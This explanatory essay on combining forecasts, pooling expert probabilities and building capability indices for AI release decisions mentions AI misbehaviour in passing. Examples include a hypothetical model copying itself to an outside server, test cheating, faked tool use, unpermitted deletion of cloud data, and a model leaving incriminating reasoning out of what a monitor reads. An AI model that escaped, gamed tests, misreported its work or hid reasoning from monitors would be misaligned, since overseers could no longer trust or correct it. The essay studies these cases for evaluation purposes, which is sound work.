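Economists have repeatedly found that simple averages of forecasts beat sophisticated weightings that should in theory be better. Stock and Watson, who combined forecasts of economic growth in seven countries, named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. The pattern has persisted in recent forecasting competitions. Wang and colleagues report that an equally weighted combination came third for yearly data in the M4 competition.

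Estimation error is the most studied explanation. Smith and Wallis showed in 2009 that when the best weights are equal, estimating them can only add noise. Others have pointed out that the best weights are often close to equal, which leaves little to gain. Qian, Rolling and colleagues review these accounts in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) and add several more. The world may change, so that weights fitted to old data no longer suit new data. Researchers usually discard poor forecasts before combining the rest, which then deserve roughly equal weights. There may also be publication bias, because people tend not to emphasise the simple average when it does badly.

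Qian and colleagues also think that forecasters often choose the wrong goal. Sometimes one forecast is already about as good as any combination could be, and the forecaster only has to find it. In other cases each forecast contains information that the others lack, and the forecaster has to find the best mixture. The data needed to find the best single forecast grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, while the data needed to find the best mixture grow almost in proportion to that number. Someone who looks for a mixture when mixing wouldn't improve the forecast therefore needs more data than necessary.

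*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) gives a later explanation, based on how researchers test for differences. Forecasters usually fit each forecasting model separately, then estimate the weights. The paper shows that after this two-step procedure, the standard tests have very little power to detect that one set of weights is better than another. In one simulation where the best weight was 0.25, a test comparing estimated weights with equal ones detected the difference less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. Frazier and colleagues propose estimating the models and weights together, which they say removes the puzzle wherever this is feasible.

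Low statistical power explains well why studies so often find no significant difference, but estimation error still seems a more convincing explanation of why equal weights sometimes perform better. The remedy is also of little use to a release committee, because it adjusts the forecasting models themselves, and a committee can't refit a laboratory exam or a specialist's opinion in the same way.

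Even so, equal weights are not safe for every collection of signals. Qian and colleagues warn that adding a poor or redundant forecast can make a simple average less accurate, as in the earlier example of averaging a test with an error variance of 1 and another with a variance of 4. Unequal weights are worth estimating when the signals differ greatly in accuracy, conditions are stable and there are dozens of past cases per signal. With less data, a developer could take the weights from published research or average the opinions of several experts, as Kuncel and colleagues suggest for employers with few applicants.

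### Using only the best signal

A more extreme approach is to ignore most of the evidence. In 1996, Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed a rule called *take the best*. To choose between two options, a person first looks at the signal with the best record. If it favours one option, she chooses that one and stops. If it doesn't separate them, she moves to the next best signal. In the worked example, a developer who put the most trust in attacks on refusals would choose version B and never learn that it saves an attacker the most time.

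For yes-or-no signals, the rule gives the same answers as any weighted sum in which each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, no combination of weaker signals can outweigh a stronger one. The rule also loses little information when the signals overlap heavily, because the later ones mostly repeat the first. It needs only a ranking of the signals, which takes less data to learn than exact weights. But it would discard most of the evidence from four equally accurate signals with independent errors, since their average has a quarter of the error variance of any one.

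Dawes notes that in the bankruptcy study a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the 60 firms correctly. Only nine of the 43 loan officers did better, and formulas with fitted weights had classified about 78% correctly on the same kind of task. With 60 firms, the 80% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and picking the best ratio after seeing the results makes it look more accurate than it is. Still, lenders have come to rely on such rules. Hogarth reports that some credit-scoring models use only one or two variables.

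### Objections to formulas

Experts sometimes know a rare fact that justifies overruling a formula. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts a man's weekly visits to the cinema until he breaks his leg. The evidence on deviations suggests, though, that experts overrule formulas far too often to improve predictions overall. A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made "obvious errors", although Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better. A developer could write down in advance which findings would override the total. If version C had copied itself to an outside server during a test, for example, its score of −1.5 should not be enough to justify deploying it.

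Conditions may also change after someone has fixed the formula. Kuncel and colleagues say linear formulas still work well with wrong weights unless a signal reverses direction, which they say nobody has observed in research on hiring. If conditions did change, an expert could choose new weights, and a formula using them would still do better than her case-by-case judgement. They also point out that the main components of a manager's job have stayed much the same for decades. AI models have changed far more in a few years, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

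Many decisions have no measurable outcome to fit weights to, which gives equal weights an advantage because they don't need fitting. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and critics said it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers which properties mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those properties alone. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones and found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the one in use and less likely to injure people. The city adopted it. The case shows that people who disagree about values can still agree on a procedure, but it can't show that the formula predicts well, because there was no outcome to compare it with.

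A more difficult objection for release decisions is that correlation measures only how well a formula ranks cases. Dawes answered that most social choices are comparative, such as picking the best students from a pool of applicants. But a release review may have only one model to consider, and reviewers need to know whether it is safe enough. With a total of −1.5, version C looks safer than most earlier models, but that total isn't a probability of harm. Converting it into one requires the record of outcomes that equal weights were supposed to make unnecessary.

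People can also game a formula they know. In the worked example, training version A on tasks similar to the cheating test might lower its cheating rate there from 9% to 3%. Its total would then fall from +1.0 to −2.0, putting it ahead of version C, even if it cheated just as often in real use. The developer could make this harder by keeping some tests secret from the training team. Overall impressions are harder to train against, but a team may still learn what kind of report impresses the committee.

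### Scoring the parts first

People who won't let a formula make the decision can still be systematic by using *structured judgement*, in which experts score each component separately, on a fixed scale, before anyone forms an overall view. Delivery room staff have long used a simple version, in which they give a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, including heart rate and breathing, and add up the points.

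A study by Einhorn (1972) shows most clearly why the components should be scored separately. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. They scored several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the same doctors' feature scores did predict survival. Hogarth adds that the doctors' scores were essential, because nobody had another way to measure the features. Many signals in a release review also depend on expert judgement, such as a specialist's opinion of how useful a model's laboratory advice would be.

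An overall impression may be more accurate if evaluators form it after scoring the parts separately. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman describes an interview he designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, one at a time, and only then gave an overall rating. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had. To Kahneman's surprise, the overall rating predicted it as well as the sum did. This evidence is Kahneman's own account of a change in procedure, and there was no randomised comparison.

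Kuncel and colleagues suggest several other compromises. Employers could use a formula to narrow a large pool of candidates, or let experts adjust the formula's score within limits and record their reasons. They think averaging several experts' judgements has the most potential, because it removes some of the inconsistency. In a survey they cite, only 2% of people who assess job candidates individually relied purely on formulas. Close to half mixed formulas with judgement, but nobody knows how well those mixtures work.

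The evidence against unstructured conversation is better. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked students to predict two fellow students' grades from background information that included their earlier grades. The students also interviewed one of the two, asking whatever they liked, and their predictions were worse for the person they had interviewed. Some interviewees secretly used a random system to choose their answers, yet their interviewers formed impressions just as confidently. In a later experiment, people said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview.

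Reviewers who spend an afternoon chatting with a new model are in effect conducting an informal interview. They may find a real fault, which the developer should then test systematically. Their general feeling that the model seems trustworthy deserves much less weight, so they should commit to a probability of harm before the conversation. They could do the same before reading vivid transcripts.

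## Pooling probabilities and checking their calibration

Suppose three reviewers estimate the probability of harm before they talk, writing down 2%, 10% and 30%, and the developer needs a single number. Most people would take the plain average, but there are other ways to average probabilities, and when the probabilities are small, the choice of method can change the decision.

### Two averages and an adjustment

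Statisticians call the plain average of *n* probabilities the *linear pool*:

$$p_{\text{linear}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$$

The main alternative averages the log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\qquad p_{\text{log-odds}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

*Extremizing* pushes a pooled probability towards 0 or 1. The developer multiplies *L* by a factor *a* above 1 before converting it back:

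$$p_{\text{extremized}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-aL}}$$

The three reviewers' log-odds are −3.89, −2.20 and −0.85, which average −2.31.

| Method | Calculation | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | (2% + 10% + 30%)/3 | 14% |
| Average of log-odds | *L* = −2.31 | 9% |
| Extremized with a factor of 1.5 | 1.5 × −2.31 = −3.47 | 3% |

If a missed detection is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. At that threshold, the developer would hold the model back under the first method and release it under the other two, even though the reviewers' opinions are the same in every row.

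The linear pool depends mostly on the highest estimates. If the first reviewer had written 0.01% instead of 2%, the pool would have fallen only from 14% to 13%. The log-odds average would have fallen from 9% to under 2%, and a single answer of 0% would have made it zero regardless of the other answers. A developer who averages log-odds therefore needs to set a minimum permitted answer. The median, 10% here, is less sensitive to stray answers at either end. Wang and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether the mean or the median forecasts better. Averages that drop the most extreme forecasts, or move them closer to the rest, look attractive when forecasters differ widely.

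*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) connects the choice of average to the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the linear pool is the number closest on average to the members' forecasts. Under log loss, the log-odds average is closest, although measuring the distance in the opposite direction makes the linear pool closest again. This argument concerns which number best represents the group and doesn't establish which is more accurate.

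Krüger also shows that the linear pool always gets a better Brier score than its members get on average, by an amount that depends only on how much they disagree. For the three reviewers the gain is 0.014, whether or not harm follows. The pool can still score worse than its best member, as it would here if harm followed, when the reviewer who said 30% would have the best score.

### How far to extremize

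There is a good reason to extremize, even though it looks like manufacturing confidence. Krüger proves that if every forecaster is calibrated and they sometimes disagree, their linear pool is underconfident. Suppose two reviewers start from a base rate of 10% and see the results of different, independent tests. Both tests fail, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, so each reviewer correctly says 25%. Somebody who saw both failures would say 50%, but both kinds of average give 25%.

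Kahn's weights for overlapping experts, given earlier, show how large the correction should be. For calibrated and equally good experts they amount to

$$\text{pooled log-odds}=\text{prior log-odds}+n_{\text{eff}}\times\text{average shift from the prior}$$

So under Kahn's assumptions the right factor is the effective number of signals. It is 2 for the two reviewers with independent tests, and 1.5 for three reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. It is close to 1 for any number of reviewers who read the same report and drew the same conclusions from it. Extremizing in that case would count the same evidence several times.

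Kahn's formula also differs from the usual one in that it pushes the estimate away from the base rate rather than away from 50%. When harm is rare, the two formulas can push the estimate in opposite directions. For the two reviewers who said 25%, the right answer was 50%. The usual formula, with the correct factor of 2, gives 10%, which is the base rate, as if neither test had failed.

The same thing happens with the estimates of 2%, 10% and 30%.

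| Extremizing by 1.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| away from 50% (the usual formula) | 3% |
| away from a base rate of 10% | 8.5% |
| away from a base rate of 1% | 24% |

A pooled estimate of 9% is mildly reassuring if one release in ten leads to harm and alarming if one in a hundred does. The usual formula ignores this base rate, and it nearly always lowers the estimate when the harm is rare. Lowering an estimate from 9% to 3% raises the log loss from 2.4 to 3.5 if harm follows, and it improves the average log loss only if harm follows in fewer than about 5.5% of such cases.

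### What forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence for extremizing comes from the geopolitical tournament described earlier, in which individual forecasters were only slightly overconfident. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why the group's average should still be made more extreme. First, the probability scale has ends. A forecaster who ought to say 2% can easily be 20 points too high but can't be more than two points too low, so random errors pull the average towards the middle. Taking the median or averaging log-odds largely avoids this. Second, each forecaster knows she has only some of the available evidence and sensibly stays cautious. The group as a whole has much more of the evidence, so every kind of average tends to be too cautious.

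Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested an extremized log-odds average in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014). It was more accurate than several widely used alternatives on forecasts that more than 1,300 people had made about 69 geopolitical events. The formula has only one factor to estimate, which limits overfitting, but 69 events is a modest number.

Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that extremizing helped ordinary forecasters much more than elite teams, whose members already shared what they knew, as Kahn's formula would predict. Like the elite teams, release reviewers who have all read the same report share their evidence, though they may not be as skilled.

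A later paper by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), divides forecasters' errors into bias, noise and missing information. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. Missing information makes forecasts vary too little with the outcome. About half of the accuracy that forecasters gained from the tournament's training, teamwork and elite teams came from less noise, and the rest came from less bias and better information.

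Averaging reduces noise, and extremizing makes up for information that is scattered across the group, but neither corrects a bias that everybody shares. If the three reviewers read the same report and still answered 2%, 10% and 30%, different test results can't explain their disagreement. They may have assumed different base rates, which they can discuss, or the spread may be mostly noise, in which case the developer should average the estimates without extremizing.

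### How to ask for the estimates

Reviewers who discuss a model before giving estimates tend to anchor on whoever speaks first, so their estimates contain less independent evidence. Researchers who study *elicitation* (getting probabilities from experts) therefore usually ask for separate estimates, allow discussion, and then ask for revised estimates.

The oldest procedure of this kind is Delphi. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and perhaps some of the reasons, and answer again, often for several rounds. Rowe and Wright reviewed the trials in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups did better than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured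 procedures. These counts don't measure the size of the differences, and the trials varied a good deal in how they ran Delphi.

A more recent version is called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage criticism. The experts don't have to agree, because a formula combines their final estimates. Murray and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this improved accuracy. They also recommend groups of no more than five, since larger ones tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion.

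The wording of the question needs as much care as the order of the steps. If reviewers of the fictional release were asked "Is this model dangerous?", they would answer several different questions. "What is the probability that this model contributes to at least one harm on this list within a year of release, with the planned safeguards in place?" would leave less to interpretation. Reviewers should also write down the base rate they started from, so that the developer can tell whether reviewers disagree about the tests or about which earlier models are comparable.

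### Turning benchmark results into probabilities

Murray and colleagues used IDEA to attach a probability to an AI benchmark. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They objected at the outset that developers report what a model can do without saying what this means for real harm.

They began with a *risk model*, which breaks a harm into steps that experts can estimate one at a time. In their model, criminals send targeted phishing emails to a large company, install malware, and steal data or money. The model has six components: the number of criminal groups, their attempts per year, the probability of success at each of the three stages, and the damage from a successful attack. Multiplying these gives the expected damage per year.

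The workshop covered only one component, the probability that a group develops and deploys working malware once its phishing has succeeded. Professional forecasters in another study had put this at 25% without help from AI. The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, each with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles and, for each one, asked experts how likely the group would be to succeed if this were the hardest puzzle its AI model could solve. Experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise their answers.

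Of 20 experts invited, seven gave usable answers, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question. The other five had worked in two separate groups, three in Group A and two in Group B. Their revised estimates for four of the puzzles average as follows.

| Hardest puzzle the AI model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
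| Finding a memory flaw in a program | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Getting round limits on input | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Escaping a restricted environment | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

According to the paper, the models of 2024 raised the probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, so the 40% to 65% range is now the relevant one, and it is where the experts disagreed most.

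Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. Group B replied that competition puzzles are tidy and isolated, unlike real malware development. On the 244-minute puzzle, discussion narrowed the range of Group A's answers from 20 points to five, and both members of Group B ended on 33%. But the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 points. Someone who watched only one group would have seen experts converge and might have mistaken their agreement for accuracy. With so few people, the gap could also be due to chance in who was in which group.

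Groups A and B disagree about how puzzles relate to real attacks, and pooling their answers can't show which group is right. The five final answers for that puzzle average 48% by either method, because the two averages hardly differ near the middle of the scale. If the other components stay fixed, Group B's 33% implies about a third more expected damage than the 25% baseline, while Group A's 58% implies more than twice the baseline damage. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of the same kind won't help. They recommend experiments that measure how much a model helps people with the actual step, and combinations of tests whose weaknesses are independent.

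Discussion fixed one apparent misunderstanding. On the easiest puzzle, one expert first answered 75%, while everyone else answered between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, that expert revised the answer to 30%. The discussion lowered the group's average from 35% to 28%, but the median was already 28% before it.

The workshop had other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. The experts didn't know how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, or whether the model could solve a puzzle reliably or only once. One expert gave a lower probability for the 123-minute puzzle than for the 42-minute one because the longer one seemed more tedious than difficult. Nobody could check any of the probabilities against real attacks.

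*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to every component of a risk model and asks each expert for a best guess and an interval. It keeps the same experts throughout because estimating one component helps with the others, but their shared errors could multiply. If a group overestimates three probabilities by 30% each, the final figure will be about 2.2 times what it should be.

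### Correcting probabilities with a record

However the developer pools the estimates, the result may be consistently too high, too low or too extreme. If there is a record of past estimates and outcomes, statisticians can fit a correction, which they call *recalibration*. The logistic version assumes a straight line on the log-odds scale:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the original estimate and *p*′ the corrected one. The intercept α moves all the estimates up or down. The slope β is above 1 if the estimates were too close to 50% and below 1 if they were too extreme. Extremizing is the special case with α = 0 and β above 1. Reviewer C said 60% when the right answer was 25%, but was correct to say 5.3% in the other cases. Correcting these estimates requires a slope of 0.54 and an intercept of −1.32.

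*Isotonic* recalibration assumes only that a higher estimate should never mean a lower probability. It sorts the cases by estimate and replaces each estimate with the observed outcome, 0 or 1. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the method averages neighbouring values until the sequence no longer falls. Here is what it does with five fictional releases.

| Original estimate | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
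|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm followed | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Corrected estimate | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

This flexibility is useful with thousands of cases, because the true correction may not be a straight line, but with only five cases it produces nonsense, including a probability of exactly 0% for two of the releases. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005), Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared the two methods on the outputs of machine-learning classifiers. The logistic fit did better when there were few cases to fit, with the cutoff somewhere between 200 and 1,000.

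Even the logistic fit needs more outcomes than an AI developer has. Suppose Reviewer C assessed all 100 fictional releases, 10 of which led to harm, and the developer somehow knows every outcome. The 95% confidence interval for the slope would run from about 0.13 to 0.96. The developer would learn that C overreacts, but not whether C's probabilities need a slight correction or a very large one. At five releases a year, collecting this record would take 20 years. Adjusting only the overall level is easier, but ten harms would still leave the odds uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. Statisticians who check medical prediction models often ask for at least 100 cases in which the event happened, which would take 1,000 releases at one harm in ten.

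Both methods fail completely for catastrophic harms, which have almost no recorded outcomes. If no release on record has led to the harm, the best-fitting correction under either method sets every probability to 0%.

### Predicting what a developer can observe

A developer can instead predict events that happen often enough to be counted. For example, it can predict that a model will lie about using its tools in 20 of every 100,000 replies, then check that prediction within weeks.

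OpenAI has gone furthest with this in published work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data. They remove each conversation's last reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or claiming to have finished work that isn't done. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

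A realistic sample is harder for a model to recognise as a test than an ordinary safety test is. When the researchers asked a model to identify tests, it flagged about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones, but at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every traditional test they tried. A model is therefore less likely to behave well in the simulation just because it has recognised a test.

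The main trial concerned GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would be the same as for the previous model.

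Across several releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether harmful content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on the difficult prompts were right in seven of those cases. The simulation didn't clearly do better than assuming no change.

| GPT-5.4 categories | Simulation closer | "No change" closer |
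|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 8 | 3 |
| Real rate changed by less | 3 | 6 |
| All 20 | 11 | 9 |

On average log loss, the measure the researchers had committed to beforehand, the simulation was no better than assuming no change. They emphasise the first row of the table, where the simulation did well. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, and guessing would win at least eight of 11 comparisons about 11% of the time. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, and a forecast of no change would capture much of that difference too.

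Combining the two forecasts might help because they have different weaknesses. The simulation has errors even when nothing changes, while the old rate misses every real change. A developer could average the two on a logarithmic scale and check the combined forecast on the next release.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The size of this problem became clear only when the forecasts were compared with real outcomes, which is a good reason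 to make such forecasts.

Outside researchers can't sample private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Predictions were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11, which is accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with long tasks that require tools, which the old chats rarely include.

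OpenAI has since included such forecasts in its system cards for new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%, and poor responses about mental health in 0.02%, down from 0.03%. The threshold for calling a change significant was loose and didn't account for the number of categories. If there were about 20, one or two would pass by chance. The card was also supposed to include a check of the forecasts for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had changed its method too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. A developer who wants a track record has to keep running the old method alongside the new one until the outcomes are known.

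The same card includes a partial check on more serious behaviour. OpenAI simulated its own employees' use of the model for programming and predicted an increase in actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size. However, some of the simulated tasks came from employees' use of an earlier version of the same model, so the prediction wasn't made entirely in advance.

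In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor behind these flags reads the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the fall could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Comparing the forecast with real use wouldn't reveal this if the same monitor supplied both numbers, because its errors would affect both. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, describes a check on such a monitor for an earlier model. The monitor caught 20 of 21 clearly serious cases but only 69% of a wider set of 63 borderline ones. A developer therefore needs people to read a sample of the unflagged conversations.

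Predicting frequent outcomes could also help calibrate the reviewers. Before each release, they could predict the rate of each kind of misbehaviour, or the probability that outsiders will publish a working attack on the model's refusals within 90 days. Twenty predictions per release would build a record much faster than one, but they wouldn't count as 20 independent cases, because a single surprise about the model can make many of them wrong at once. A reviewer who predicts rude or dishonest replies well may still be badly wrong about biological weapons, where she has no feedback and the causes are different.

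Simulation also can't find harms that are too rare to appear in its sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including at least one, while a product with 10 million conversations a day would produce one daily on average. The researchers suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where trouble is likely and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. That works only if somebody can guess which conversations those are, and it fails if the new model can do something dangerous that nobody asked the old one to do.

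## Combining capability benchmarks into one index

Reviewers need some idea of how capable a new model is to guess what it might do that its predecessor couldn't. Developers publish scores on dozens of capability benchmarks, and several organisations combine such scores into a *composite index*, which gives each model one number. An index's builders must choose the benchmarks, put the scores on a common scale, weight them, decide how to handle missing results, and add everything up. Each choice can change which model ranks first.

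### Three averages, three winners

Suppose three fictional models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have taken three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science exam | 60% | 69% | 70% |
| Programming tasks | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| Abstract puzzles | 80% | 44% | 20% |
| Average score (higher is better) | 56.7 | 50.7 | 43.3 |
| Average after rescaling (higher is better) | 33.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
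| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.67 |

Ash has the highest average score because the puzzle scores vary most and dominate the total, as the raw attack counts would have in the earlier example. The rescaled average sets the worst score on each benchmark to 0 and the best to 100, and the middle score keeps its relative place between them. Birch has the highest rescaled average because it is just behind the leader on two benchmarks and well ahead of Cedar on the puzzles. Cedar has the best average rank because ranks ignore the size of the gaps, so its two one-point leads over Birch count for more than Birch's 24-point lead on the puzzles.

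None of these averages is right in general. Rescaling by range assumes that the gap between the best and worst model is equally important on every benchmark, which is odd when all three models did about equally well on the science exam. It also magnifies noise, so an error of three points on that exam becomes an error of 30.

Another problem with average ranks is that they depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose the developer adds two weak models, Elm and Fir, which come last on the first two benchmarks but score 30% and 35% on the puzzles. Birch is still second on every benchmark, so its average rank stays at 2. Cedar drops from third to fifth on the puzzles, and its average rank worsens from 1.67 to 2.33. Birch now ranks ahead of Cedar, although neither model has changed. Rescaled scores can also shift when a new model sets a new best or worst score, unless the developer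 fixes both ends of the scale in advance.

Missing results cause trouble for all three methods. If nobody had run the puzzles on Cedar and the developer averaged the remaining scores, Cedar would get 55% and overtake Birch. Gaps like this are common in real data. Epoch AI records that GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, so its mathematics average would be 48.5% with both results and 78% without the second. An index builder can require results for every model on every test, fill the gaps with guesses based on similar models, or estimate how hard each benchmark is and adjust for it.

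### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI takes the third option in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, it assumes that

$$\text{expected score}=S\big(a(C-D)\big)\qquad S(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

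*C* is the model's ability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its slope. The logistic function *S* turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a steeper slope makes the expected score change faster around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ability of 150, *a*(*C* − *D*) on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.966, so the expected score is 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.966)), or 72%. The same model's expected score on WeirdML is 59%.

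The calculation also works backwards, from scores to ability. Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and 45% on WeirdML. The ARC-AGI score implies an ability of 145.4 + ln(0.72/0.28)/0.21, or 149.9, and the WeirdML score implies 142.9. If both scores are equally noisy, the least-squares estimate from the two together is about 148.8. This is much closer to the ARC-AGI figure because ARC-AGI separates models more sharply at that level. Nobody has to set the weights by hand, and they change with the model's ability. At an ability of 170, the expected scores are 99% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML, so WeirdML becomes more informative because ARC-AGI scores can rise almost no further.

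In practice, Epoch has to estimate the difficulties and slopes along with the abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, to estimate 255 unknown values. It started with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all together to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.

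Estimating model ability and test difficulty together makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link them. Say an old model scored 50% on an easy test and a new model scored 50% on a hard one. A third model took both and got 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the third model's ability is 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The hard test is therefore 20 points harder, and the new model is 20 points more able than the old one. But if the third model had been trained specifically for the easy test, the hard test would look harder than it is, and the new model's estimated ability would be too high.

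### Scale and uncertainty

The formula uses only the difference between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would fit the data equally well. So would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, an ECI of zero doesn't mean zero ability, and these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI notes that these two models have no uncertainty on this scale, and that every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

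Epoch now estimates the index with a Bayesian model. It draws thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the data, rather than looking for one best set. Epoch publishes each AI model's average over these draws, with a 90% interval that leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Alexander Barry and Emilia Álvarez of Epoch AI announced the change in November 2026, saying that it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets them compare models directly.

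Direct comparison is useful because published intervals often overlap. Before the change, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 an ECI of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. A reader can't tell from the overlap alone how likely it is that Claude Fable 5 is ahead, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty would shift both scores together. With Bayesian draws, Epoch can estimate that likelihood by counting how often one model's ability exceeds the other's.

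Uncertainty is greatest for models that score near 0% or 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a simplified calculation in which a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95% implies 176 ± 4. This assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level. Epoch's own statistical model assumes less noise near the ends, which would make the uncertainty grow by a factor of about 2.3 instead of five. Under both assumptions, the strongest new models are the hardest to place. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page comparing that model with others, already lists a best score of 100% on that tier. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

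### A weighted average, and what revisions do to it

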